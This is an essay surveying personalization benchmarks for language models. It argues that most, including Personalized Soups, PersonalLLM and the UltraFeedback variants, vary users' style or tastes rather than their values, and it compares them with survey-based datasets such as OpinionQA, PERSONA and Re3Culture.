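# Style or values: what personalization benchmarks for language models test

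## What an assistant can adapt to: style, tastes, stances and values

Personalization means adapting a language model's answers to the individual user. A personalization benchmark tests this with a dataset and a scoring rule. The dataset contains information about each user, such as past choices or a written profile, and the score measures how well the model's answers fit that user.

Critics object that users in many of these benchmarks differ in little besides how they like answers written. They may differ over bullet points or warmth, but not over whether a grown child must put a parent first. A model could therefore score well and still serve people poorly when they disagree about right and wrong. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) makes a similar complaint about methods. It argues that most techniques for adapting to individuals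 rely on assigned personas, task-specific signals, demonstrations of behaviour or style adjustments, and that these miss the principles a person carries from one situation to the next. Among 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the paper found a tension between values in a quarter of those asking for personal advice. The complaint therefore matters most for advice and probably much less for debugging code.

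### Preference pairs and reward models

Most work on personalization starts from preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which of them a user prefers. A reward model is a model that scores answers to predict which one people, or one particular person, will prefer. Write the score of answer *y* to prompt *x* as *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

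$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. Training minimizes the sum of −log σ(gap) over all pairs to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives this loss and lists its weaknesses: the formula can't represent ties, it reduces every quality of an answer to one number, and the resulting models tend to favour long answers. The single number is the weakness that matters here, because a gap of 2 might come from a friendlier tone or from a different view of what children owe their parents, and the score doesn't show which.

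A reward model that all users share also averages conflicting preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates this with two users, one who prefers a formal answer and one who prefers a casual answer. The shared model scores the answers about equally and satisfies neither user. If a share *q* of users picks the formal answer, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(*q*/(1−*q*)), which is zero for an even split and 0.85 if 70% pick the formal answer. In the 70% case, a system that returns the higher-scoring answer writes formally to everyone, including the 30% who prefer a casual answer.

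The remedy is to let the score depend on the user as well: *r*(*x*, *y*, *u*). *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes one common construction, which comes from an earlier method called LoRe:

$$r(x,y,u) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u$$

Here *e*(*x*, *y*) is a list of numbers that represents the answer, the columns of *V* are a small set of scoring directions that all users share, and *w<sub>u</sub>* records how much user *u* cares about each direction. For a new user, the system only has to estimate a few weights. The pairs in the training data determine whether a direction stands for style, a value or something else.

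The same holds when researchers fit Bradley–Terry scores to whole models separately for each user. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) did this for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two models, and found that the aggregate ranking fails to capture most users' own preferences. They related the differences to users' topics and writing style. This is good evidence that users differ, but because the study describes them by topic and style, it doesn't show whether any of them differ over values.

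Many benchmarks also replace the human voter with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare answers. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that these judgments can shift with the order and verbosity of the answers. The effect of verbosity is a problem when users are supposed to differ in how long they want answers to be. *APM* (2026), a method for evaluating style personalization, is meant to distinguish inferring a user's preferences from exploiting these biases.

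### Levels of difference, and a test

Suppose a user asks whether to move an ageing mother into a care home. Some users want three sentences and others want a page. Length is a style attribute, meaning a feature of how an answer is expressed that can change while its position and advice stay the same. Formality, reading level and warmth are also style attributes. Users also differ in what they already know. A nurse, for example, needs no explanation of a care assessment. Assumed knowledge changes how much an answer explains but usually not what it advises, so it is close to style.

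A taste is a liking or practical constraint with little moral weight, such as wanting a home with a garden or one on a train line. It affects the content of an answer, not just its style. A stance is the position an answer takes on a disputed question, in this case whether it is right to move the mother. A value is a principle, such as duty to family or personal autonomy, that a person endorses on reflection and uses to settle trade-offs.

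These levels are easy to confuse when the only evidence is a record of choices. A travel assistant may learn that a user never books flights. This is a taste if the user fears flying or has a tight budget, but if the reason is the climate, the user probably also holds views about diet, voting and how to raise children, which the booking history does not reveal. In an example about stances from Hegemann and colleagues, a teacher has always refused thesis extensions, so an email assistant working only from these precedents refuses one to a student with a family emergency. The teacher would have granted it, because in a case this severe the teacher values care for the student above the rule. Researchers often make a similar mistake. In a review of 94 papers on AI value alignment, cited by Hegemann and colleagues, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values.

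Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, needed a rule for telling these levels apart when they built Re3Culture, a dataset of value judgments from people in four Asian cultures. They had a language model, GPT-5.2, sort candidate questions into four categories:

- N: the request is too unclear to classify.
- A: facts or explicit rules determine the answer, as with the price of a care home.
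- B: the user has already settled the stance and the main action, and only expression or implementation remains. Someone who has chosen a home and wants help with a kind letter to her mother belongs here.
- C: values or social norms must still determine the judgment, the trade-off or the action.

Only C questions stayed in the pool. The distinction between B and C also gives a working test for classifying preference pairs. In a style pair, the two answers share a stance and a main recommendation and differ only in style attributes. In a value pair, the answers favour different values, and those values determine the judgment or the action.

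When we apply the test to answers instead of questions, a C question can yield a style pair. For example, two answers that both advise keeping the mother with her family, one in forty words and the other in four hundred, differ in style however loaded the question is. A benchmark full of moral dilemmas might therefore test only length and tone.

Vocabulary is also a poor guide. Yao and colleagues instructed the classifier not to infer C from words such as respect, loyalty or family obligation alone. The letter to the mother could contain all of them and still belong in B. Two answers can also reach the same recommendation from different values. One adviser says to keep the mother at home because a daughter owes her that; another says so because the mother wants to stay and it is her life. These answers differ in more than expression, so they form a value pair. Later in the filtering, Yao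 and colleagues had a judge model score value priorities, stance and justification separately, so that a shared conclusion would not hide a difference in reasons.

The distinction is usable but not sharp. GPT-5.2 made the right keep-or-discard decision for 81 of 100 held-out questions. Keeping every question would have been right for 55, the number that people had labelled C. GPT-5.2 was much weaker at telling N, A and B apart, giving the exact label for 26 of the other 45 questions. These results came after the team had tuned the prompt on human-labelled examples.

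### Wanting, and wanting to want

The idea that a value is more than a strong preference owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who proposed in 1971 that the structure of their will distinguishes persons. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because it is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move one to act. Frankfurt's doctor has a second-order desire without the volition, since he wants to feel a patient's craving for a drug in order to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. A "wanton" addict has the same craving but no view about which desire he should act on.

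The volition is the part that applies to values. Someone who values family duty wants it to override the wish to stay in bed when the two conflict on a weekend, whereas someone who likes bullet points seldom has an opinion on whether that preference should guide what they do.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction to AI by testing whether models pick up a user's values or only surface habits. They told raters that a shallow preference is something you want, such as blue Skittles over red ones, and a deep value is something you want to want upon reflection, such as being just. Excluding midpoint ratings, 28 raters agreed with the researchers' sorting 70% of the time, and 91% of the time when the analysis included only the shallow items chosen for the benchmark. The higher figure makes the distinction look a little clearer than it is, because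 the team had first dropped every item that raters did not, on average, consider shallow. On a scale from −2 (deep) to 2 (shallow), the values averaged −0.98 and the candidates for shallow preferences averaged 0.34, barely past the middle. People seem fairly sure about what counts as a value but less sure that a given stylistic habit is trivial.

Frankfurt's account has known difficulties, and the Pomona notes describe two. A person can also have desires about second-order desires, so it is unclear why the account should stop at the second order. Second-order desires also may not always express what someone really wants. A son who grew up hearing that decent people never use care homes may endorse that rule on reflection and still be better off without it. An assistant that accepts his stated values without question will help him follow the rule.

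Another way to draw the line is to ask whether someone must be mistaken when two people disagree. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* defines a faultless disagreement as one in which A believes *p*, B believes not-*p*, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the work well, and it seems that neither should change her mind. Similarly, people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't assume that one of them is wrong, as they would if they disagreed about how many people were in a room.

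There is a short argument that no disagreement can be faultless. Suppose A believes *p* and B believes not-*p*. Either *p* or not-*p* is the case. If *p*, then B believes something untrue, and if not-*p*, then A does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is at fault. Realists accept this conclusion. Others reply that the two parties never disagreed, because each was only reporting a preference. Kölbel defends faultless disagreement with a form of relativism that rejects one of the argument's premises.

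It seems natural to say that people who disagree about sardines are merely reporting their preferences, but much less natural to say this of people who disagree about morals. If Jane's claim that eating meat is wrong only reports her disapproval, and Eric's claim that it is permitted only reports his lack of disapproval, both claims can be true and the two have nothing to argue about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Disagreement* gives this as a common objection to the view that moral claims only report attitudes. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly associate shallow preferences with faultless disagreement, and deep values with disagreement in which one side seems to be wrong. Their claim is about how people tend to treat the two. It doesn't settle whether moral disagreement can be faultless, since Kölbel lists moral value among the candidate topics for faultless disagreement.

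In practice, adapting to a user's style is very different from adapting to their values. An assistant can write briefly to one user and at length to another, and neither has grounds to object to what the other received. But if it tells one daughter that she owes her mother a home and tells another that she does not, each may think the assistant gave the other bad advice.

### Two frameworks for measuring values

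Researchers need a way to describe values in order to build a value pair or say whose values an answer fits. Two frameworks recur in this field. In *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*, Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz call the traditions behind them the dominant ones in the social sciences.

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance" that guide people's lives. Unlike attitudes and norms, which concern particular actions or objects, values apply across situations, and each person ranks them. Schwartz arranges ten values in a circle, where neighbours share a motivation and values far apart conflict. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) lie opposite achievement and power. Pursuing personal success, for example, tends to get in the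 way of helping people who need one's time. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, and hedonism falls between stimulation and achievement. Samples from 67 nations support this structure.

If a stance correlates most strongly with one value, the circle predicts that its correlations with the other values will decrease steadily in both directions from that value. Schwartz illustrates this with more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, who rated the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with universalism and hedonism and negatively with tradition and conformity.

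A value profile records how much weight a person gives to each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh build theirs from a later version of the theory with 19 values. Respondents read 57 short descriptions of a person and rate on a six-point scale how similar they are to the person described. The researchers average the ratings for each value and compare each average with the respondent's own mean. The profile therefore shows how important each value is relative to the respondent's other values, so someone who rates everything highly does not appear to hold every value strongly.

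The Inglehart–Welzel map describes societies on two axes, using data from the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since 1981. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020) summarizes traditional values as stressing religion, parent-child ties, deference to authority and the traditional family. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values, which the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page describes as running from pure survival to quality of life, trust and self-realization. A summary at KTH, a Swedish university, reports that the two axes explain more than 70% of the variance between countries in a factor analysis of ten indicators.

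That figure concerns countries, but an assistant talks to individuals. The survey programme asks a question close to the care-home one, whether adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents. *Children's sense of what they owe aging parents varies across Europe* reports that 93% of respondents agreed in Georgia, 87% in Croatia, 76% in Italy and 73% in France. Countries differ, but about one in four French respondents did not agree, so a model that inferred a user's view from a French address would often be wrong.

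### The care-home question in four answers

Suppose the mother is 82, lives alone and has fallen twice, and her daughter works full time in another city. In Schwartz's circle of values, duty to family draws on tradition, conformity and benevolence, while personal autonomy falls under self-direction. Each of the four answers below reflects either duty or autonomy and is either short or long.

| | Duty to family | Personal autonomy |
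| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Keep her with family. Have her move in with you, and treat a care home as the last resort. | Choose a good care home with her. You can be a loving daughter without giving up your work. |
| Long | Keep her with family. She looked after you, and this is when she needs it returned. Clear a room, ask your brother to take alternate weekends, and pay for a carer during working hours. Consider a home only if her medical needs outgrow what the family can manage. | Choose a good care home with her. You are entitled to your own life, and she will keep more of hers where help is at hand. Visit three places together, let her pick, and agree on which days you will come. Take her in only if that is what you both want. |

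Four answers make six possible pairs. Two are style pairs, each within a column, and two are value pairs, each within a row and matched on length. In the two diagonal pairs, style and values both differ, which makes the label hard to interpret.

A toy reward shows why. Suppose a user gives an answer *a* points for being short and *b* points for favouring duty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing a short duty answer over a long autonomy answer is σ(*a* + *b*). A user who cares only about brevity (*a* = 2, *b* = 0) and a user who cares only about duty (*a* = 0, *b* = 2) both choose the short duty answer 88% of the time. When the choice is between a short autonomy answer and a long duty answer, the first user picks the short one 88% of the time and the second 12%. A dataset that contains only the first comparison cannot be used to distinguish these users, however many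 choices it records.

The example is also simplified, because a user who values self-direction might be thinking of the mother's autonomy. If she wants to stay in her own flat, that user could reject both the care home and the spare room. A person's values narrow down the stances they might take, but don't always determine which one.

### Where style carries values

The fixed-stance test assumes that expression can vary without changing anything else. This is often true, but some attributes, such as length, are neutral in one answer and involve a value judgment in another. *APM* argues that style personalization, unlike content personalization, does not directly affect the information users receive. This is mostly right for tone. But a forty-word answer about the care home has to leave something out, and whether it omits the mother's wishes or the daughter's job is a choice between values.

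Hedging can also affect how an answer scores on values, though it looks like a matter of style. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, contains grading rubrics for a set of values. The rubric for "pragmatic solutions" penalizes burying useful guidance under excessive hedging, while the rubric for "realistic expectations" rewards honest assessments that reflect limitations and uncertainties. Removing the sentence "she may not settle, and some people never do" from an answer that recommends a care home would probably raise its score on the first rubric and lower it on the second, even though the recommendation stays the same.

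Deference raises a similar difficulty. In Schwartz's theory, conformity means subordination to people one deals with often, such as parents, teachers and bosses. "You might ask your mother whether she would consider it" and "Tell your mother what you have decided" could both introduce the same plan, but the first leaves the decision to the mother and the second leaves it to the user.

Whether a form of address is only a matter of style can depend on the language. Ashkinaze and colleagues list form of address (formal titles or first names) among their candidates for shallow preferences, which seems right for how a chatbot greets a customer in English. But in Korean or Japanese, verb forms mark the relative standing of speaker and listener, and writing to a father-in-law in plain forms can amount to refusing him respect. Re3Culture includes respect for elders among its family topics, yet the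 judge that compared answers across cultures was instructed to ignore wording and politeness. This keeps style out of the scores, but it would also exclude a value that a speaker expresses only through grammar.

Gendered wording can be the hardest to notice. Two answers may recommend the same care rota, but one says "a daughter will usually want to take this on" and the other says "one of you will need to take this on". A reader who thinks care is women's work will find the first wording natural, while another reader will find it insulting. Under the definitions above, the two answers form a value pair, even though they differ by only a few words.

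## What widely used personalization datasets vary

Most personalization datasets use invented users. Their designers list things a user might like, then have a program or a language model choose answers on each user's behalf. The users can disagree only about what is on the list. The prompts also limit disagreement, because two people who differ over family duty will choose the same answer to a question about sorting a spreadsheet. The labeller's criteria matter too, because if the labeller chooses by length alone, the label on a pair where one answer favours a care home and the other opposes it reflects only length, and the difference in stance becomes noise.

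### Personalized Soups

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, built a dataset whose users differ only in how they like answers written. There are three dimensions, each with two opposed preferences:

| Dimension | One preference | Its opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand the answer | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
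| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and funny, like a close friend | Unfriendly |

Each user has one preference from each row, so there are eight types of user. One type wants short, friendly answers fit for a child, and another wants exhaustive, unfriendly answers fit for a specialist.

For training, the team took 10,000 prompts from GPT4-Alpaca, a collection of instructions for teaching models to follow requests. They added one of the six preferences to a prompt and had an open model, Tulu-30B, write two answers. GPT-4 then chose the answer that better fit that preference. The team also trained the reward model on comparisons with a neutral answer and a negative one. They then trained a separate copy of a smaller model for each preference. For each user, they averaged the weights of the three copies that matched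 the user's preferences, and the method is named after this blending.

For each label, GPT-4 compared two answers on a single preference, such as which was friendlier. If the prompts had included the care-home question, with one answer for the home and one against, GPT-4 would still have chosen the friendlier answer, and the stance could have affected its choice only by accident.

The evaluation prompts leave even less room for values. Jang and colleagues picked 50 by hand from the Koala test set, looking for prompts that needed open-ended answers. They also deleted wording that asked for a particular reading level, since it would have clashed with some users' preferences. The 50 include requests to list the layers of TCP/IP with one protocol for each, to explain duck typing in programming, and to say when brewers add hops. People with opposed views on religion or the family would want the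 same protocols listed. By a generous count, values might matter in five prompts, including one about the threat of climate change and what to do about it, and one about whether a boy and a girl can ever be just best friends.

Even on those five, stance does not affect the score. GPT-4 or one of 24 crowdworkers compares two answers on each of the user's three preferences and records a win (+1), a tie (0) or a loss (−1). The sum decides the result. An answer that recommends a carbon tax and one that opposes it would tie if they were equally simple, short and friendly.

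Some of the published sample answers contradict one another. Asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the model tells most users that it is a fruit, but tells the user who wants a simple, concise and sassy answer that it is neither. The user types don't include views about bananas, so the contradiction is a small model's mistake. Sassy and sarcastic answers were later additions to the style dimension.

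Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their list of preferences is incomplete. They write that preferences vary "not only on aesthetic axes, but also on semantics", citing a comparison of language models' opinions with US polls as an example, and that real people may not be bound by a list drawn up in advance. Their method does not require the preferences to be about style. Someone could replace "choose a response that is friendly" with "choose a response that puts duty to family first" and run the same pipeline, although the new preference would be irrelevant to most of the 50 evaluation prompts.

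### More users, similar differences

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) defines 13 features that a program can measure in a text. Some are superficial, such as length or the number of adverbs. Others depend slightly on meaning, such as how many words in the answer are synonyms of words in the prompt. A simulated user either likes or dislikes each feature, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users, about a thousand times as many as the eight in Personalized Soups. To label a pair, a program adds up the features the user likes, subtracts those the user dislikes, and picks the answer with the higher total. The prompts come from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of rated answers, and some may well raise moral questions. But the simulated users respond to an answer's moral content only as far as it affects the measured features,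 such as the number of adverbs or synonyms, so having thousands of users doesn't mean that they differ over anything important.

The Multifaceted Collection is larger still, and the paper that introduces it does use the term "value". In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) define a value as a textual description of a quality that a desirable response should have. By that definition, a liking for bullet points is a value. The team wrote 107 of these descriptions by hand, under the headings of style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. Using them as examples, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three new sets of preferences for each of 65,653 instructions, which produced nearly 800,000 distinct descriptions. It also turned each set into a system message, meaning standing instructions that a model reads before the user's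 request, and wrote an answer to match. Each preference pair combines the answer written for one system message with an answer written for a different one. The first is labeled as preferred without anyone comparing the two.

The hand-written list is a good guide to how these users can differ. Of its 107 entries, 66 come under style, and 45 of those are tones such as polite, funny or aloof. Another five describe how much the reader already knows. Morality gets two entries, "moral and ethical" and "culturally inclusive", and neither divides users the way tradition and autonomy do, since few people ask for an immoral answer. "Liberalism" is listed as a tone, next to traits such as neuroticism and curiosity. In the team's worked example, someone wants a Python function that finds the longer of two strings, and the moral value attached to the request is "Ensures code ethics". GPT-4 Turbo fitted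 new preferences to each instruction, so some of the 800,000 preferences may concern real moral differences, but only by chance. More than a fifth of the instructions come from one collection of coding questions.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) introduces three tasks that differ more from one another. In ELIX, short for "Explain Like I'm X", users differ in education. The easy version has five levels, from elementary school to expert, and questions such as how beaches form. The hard version has 550 users who may be expert in one subject and beginners in another, like a doctoral student in computer science who knows little biology. Both versions vary how much knowledge an answer can assume, which is close to style.

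In the Reviews task, a model writes reviews of films, books and television programmes for users who want them either positive or negative, and either concise or verbose. Sentiment is more than style, because a positive and a negative review take opposite positions on a film. But a user who wants positive reviews wants them for every film, so the position isn't based on a principle or an opinion about cinema.

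Roleplay, the broadest of the three, has 1,500 personas built from age, location and gender. GPT-4o wrote the questions, some for all personas and some tied to a trait, such as questions about retirement for older personas. To get varied answers, the team first prompted a model for different viewpoints on a question and then for an answer from each viewpoint. For "How can I learn to cook a delicious meal?", the viewpoints include watching a video, using a recipe book and taking a class. A language model then chose between pairs of answers on the persona's behalf. The team presented each pair in both orders and dropped it if the choice changed.

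Many persona descriptions had too little detail to determine a preference. If a description did not mention diet, the model might prefer vegan cake recipes for that persona in one pair and a steakhouse in another. In such cases the team had a model choose at random and add a line to the description so that later choices would match. This makes the persona consistent about food, but gives it no reason for avoiding meat that would also apply to other questions. Roleplay users differ mainly in tastes, as Singh and colleagues intended.

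The UltraFeedback variants are harder to classify. GPT-4 scored each answer in UltraFeedback separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used these scores to define simulated users. In the two-user version, UF-P-2, one user always picks the more helpful answer and the other always picks the more honest one. UF-P-4 has a user for each of the four scores. Both versions leave out pairs on which all users agree, as *CoPL* (2025), a later method for learning individual preferences, also describes. The two users in UF-P-2 therefore disagree about every remaining pair, so a single past choice is enough, in principle, to identify the user.

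The honesty user in UF-P-2 follows the honesty score on every prompt, even arithmetic. No user in either version has a reason to want a less honest answer, such as sparing someone's feelings, though honesty is a value and a person who ranks it above kindness might want to hear how badly some residents take to a care home. The four users are more like grading criteria than people. Poddar and colleagues justify their method by citing the "social, moral, and political values" that inform preferences, yet in their opening illustration one group of users wants detailed answers and the other wants concise ones. In their small Pets dataset, the two users differ almost purely in taste. They rank cats, dogs, birds and rabbits, and they agree about the best and worst pet but disagree about the middle two.

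### Users made from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted users whose differences nobody had listed in advance. They took 10,402 open-ended prompts from existing alignment datasets and collected answers from eight strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Ten open-source reward models then scored every answer. A simulated user *i* is a weighted mix of the ten:

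$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{ib}\, RM_b(x,y)$$

Here *RM<sub>b</sub>* is the score from reward model *b* and *w<sub>ib</sub>* is the weight that user *i* gives it. The team drew each user's weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so they add up to 1. A parameter α controls how evenly the weights are spread. When α is large, every user resembles the average of the ten reward models, and when it is very small, each user is nearly identical to one of them.

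In their main analyses, Zollo and colleagues set α to 0.05. The expected sum of a user's squared weights is then (α + 1)/(10α + 1) = 0.7, the same as for a user who relied equally on about 1.4 reward models. A typical user's preferences therefore come mostly from one reward model, with small contributions from the others, and users differ in whatever ways the ten models' scores differ.

The team hoped that the answers would vary in political viewpoint and culture, among other things. To find out what drove users' choices, they fitted a separate regression for each of 1,000 simulated users, predicting whether an answer was among that user's favourites or least favourites. The predictors included formality, educational value, emotions such as joy and caring, length, parts of speech and formatting. Users tended to like educational answers and dislike very formal ones, though to different degrees,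 and they had no uniform preference for length or bullet points. None of the predictors described was political or moral, so the regressions could hardly have revealed any difference in values.

PersonalLLM may not contain large differences in values. Developers usually train reward models on choices pooled from many people. Barreto and colleagues, who also used PersonalLLM, observe that such models reflect an average and tend to agree considerably. They had to discard every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the rest. The eight answers to each prompt also come from assistants that probably all gave careful, balanced replies to contested questions, so a user with strong views would have little to choose between.

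However, the reward models evidently do not all lean the same way on social questions. The team had their simulated users answer questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of US survey questions, and the spread of answers matched the public's with a score of 0.839, where 1 would be perfect. That is higher than the score of any language model in the original OpinionQA study. But the score compares populations one question at a time, so it would not change if the simulated users randomly swapped answers with one another, separately for each question. Such swapping would destroy any link between a user's views on religion, abortion and immigration. The views of people with values are linked in this way, and an assistant would need those links to apply what it learned from one question to the next.

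### Writing habits and everyday constraints

LaMP, which Salemi and colleagues released in 2023, uses text by real people. A model receives things a person has written or chosen before and must predict what the same person did next, in seven tasks that include tagging films, rating products, and writing headlines, paper titles and email subject lines. The person's own text or choice is the correct answer, so the benchmark has the advantage of not needing an artificial labeller. For the writing tasks, however, the score measures overlap with the words the person used. If a newspaper headline had a political slant, a model that reproduced it would score a little better, but so would one that learned to write short headlines without verbs. LaMP mostly tests writing habits, though the film and product tasks also test some taste.

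PrefEval (Zhao et al., 2025) tests whether a model remembers and follows preferences a user has stated. The dataset has 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, covering 20 everyday topics such as travel, food, entertainment and shopping. For example, a user might mention that they never fly and, after a long stretch of unrelated conversation, ask how best to get from Paris to Rome. An LLM judge checks whether the answer follows the preference. These preferences affect the content of answers as well as their style, but most of them are tastes. Some, such as a vegan diet, may have moral roots, but a model only has to suggest vegan food to pass.

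The Chatbot Arena voters whom Gârbacea, Wang and Tan studied are also real people whose differences over values remain unmeasured. *APM* is explicitly about style.

### Datasets with opinions and beliefs

Some datasets do contain the disagreements that critics say are missing. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA in 2023 from about 1,500 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. One question asks how worried people are about computer programs making hiring decisions, and another asks whether men and women are basically similar in their hobbies and interests. Because the polls record respondents' politics, religion, income and other traits, researchers can compare a model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups. GlobalOpinionQA, also from 2023, covers other countries, using questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey.

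Survey datasets record real disagreements between real people, but the model only has to pick an option. The daughter with the ageing mother wants advice about what to do, and selecting "agree" on a question about filial duty is a small part of giving it. Singh and colleagues make the same point, noting that methods for personalizing survey answers had not been validated on open-ended questions.

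Researchers also tend to use both datasets to compare groups. For example, Lee and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA to measure how far their model's probabilities for each option were from the answers of people in the United States and Japan. Matching a group's answers is a different goal from matching one person's. If a question splits a country 60 to 40, a model that answers at random in those proportions matches the country perfectly but gives a randomly chosen respondent's own answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

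PERSONA (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) has 1,586 personas, which follow US census data and include ideology and religion along with age, job and personality. Many of its 3,868 prompts are on contested topics. A language model plays each persona and chooses between written answers. A devout persona and a secular one can therefore disagree about an answer on assisted dying because of their beliefs, which is impossible in Personalized Soups.

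It is uncertain whether real devout and secular people would make the choices the model makes for them. The model has to guess what a person with a given profile would want, and it may rely on stereotypes or understate the differences between people. Zollo and colleagues had a reward model choose answers for 500 personas from a different collection, and found that a majority of the personas chose the same answer for close to 90% of the prompts. Among their own simulated users, a majority agreed on only about half of the prompts. That experiment did not use PERSONA's profiles, but its result is a reason for caution because the method of having one model imagine many people is similar.

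Re3Culture, which has filtered questions and human judgments, focuses most on values. PRISM and Community Alignment are large collections of feedback from real people in many countries.

### The datasets side by side

The last column uses the levels defined earlier: style, taste, stance and value.

| Dataset | Users | What they disagree about | Prompts | Source of the labels | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
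| Personalized Soups | 8 invented types | Expertise, length, friendliness | General instructions | GPT-4; crowdworkers for some tests | Style |
| Thirteen-feature users | Up to 8,192 invented types | Length, adverbs, synonyms and similar features | UltraFeedback | A formula | Style |
| ELIX | 5 education levels, or 550 users with mixed expertise | How much the answer should explain | Requests for explanations | Language model | Assumed knowledge, close to style |
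| Multifaceted Collection | About 197,000 system messages | Mostly tone, format, depth and background knowledge | General instructions, many on coding | Follow from how the pairs are built | Mostly style |
| Reviews | Invented types | Length, positive or negative verdict | Films, books, television | Language model | Style, and stance without a reason |
| Roleplay | 1,500 personas from age, location and gender | Recommendations suited to the persona | Everyday questions | Language model | Taste |
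| Pets | 2 invented users | Ranking of the two middle pets | Questions about pets | Follow from the rankings | Taste |
| UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 | 2 or 4 invented users | Which quality score counts | UltraFeedback | Existing GPT-4 scores | Answer quality |
| PersonalLLM | Random mixes of 10 reward models | Formality, emotion, length, formatting; values unmeasured | Open-ended chat | Reward models | Style, as far as anyone has measured |
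| LaMP | Real people with past texts | Wording, tags, ratings | Headlines, titles, emails, reviews | The person's own text or choice | Style and taste |
| PrefEval | Invented users with one stated preference each | Likes, dislikes and constraints | Everyday advice | LLM judge | Taste |
| Arena voters (2026) | 115 real people | Which model answers better | Their own questions | Their own votes | Unknown |
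| OpinionQA | US survey respondents, in 60 groups | Social and political questions | Multiple choice | Respondents | Stance |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey respondents in many countries | Social and political questions | Multiple choice | Respondents | Stance |
| PERSONA | 1,586 synthetic personas | Ideology, religion and personal traits | Many contested topics | Language model | Stance and value, imagined |
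| Re3Culture (2026) | People in four Asian cultures | Judgments that depend on values or norms | Questions filtered for values | People | Value |

### Why designers choose style

The simplest reason is cost. Singh and colleagues describe human annotation as expensive and unreliable, and recruiting a varied set of users adds to the difficulty. Data on users who disagree was also scarce when this work began. Poddar and colleagues say they made their own datasets because few public ones contained divergent preferences.

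Style is also easy to check. Barreto and colleagues wanted to vary the number of raters and how much they differed, so they needed to know exactly what each rater liked. A program can count adverbs without error. Friendliness needs human judgment, but crowdworkers can say which answer is friendlier even if they don't prefer friendly answers. They can also label values, for example by judging which of two answers puts more weight on duty to family. But people will disagree more often about these labels, and the designer first has to write answers that differ in the intended value and little else.

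Datasets may also avoid values because they are controversial. Barreto and colleagues count it as a merit that their features are "devoid of inherent valence", so that liking adverbs, for example, is neither good nor bad. Singh and colleagues say explicitly in their ethics statement that they omitted value-based personalization and concentrated on preferences such as those about travel, where amplifying a user's biases would be benign. They worry that the same algorithm could create echo chambers in political settings. Zollo and colleagues raise a related concern about having a model guess the preferences of people of a given race, gender or age, which one might consider discriminatory on its face.

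These are respectable reasons, and the one about harm probably deserves the most weight. But it also supports the critics' case, because if designers leave values out to avoid harmful mistakes, their benchmarks cover the part of personalization where mistakes matter least.

Some designers would reply that they never aimed for realism. Zollo and colleagues compare their dataset to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that drove progress in computer vision. They write that telling apart 120 breeds of dog is not a realistic task, but that methods that did better on ImageNet also did better in real applications. In their view, a personalization benchmark needs users who are varied and hard to predict, whatever the source of the variety. This is a fair defence of building such a dataset, but it does not justify describing the results as adaptation to people's values, as some papers do.

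### Preferences in place of values

Papers on value alignment also use "values" loosely. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who reported the earlier finding that 82% of these papers treated preferences as a stand-in for values, also found in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that 79% of the papers they reviewed neither defined nor described values. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% did not specify which group's values they meant.

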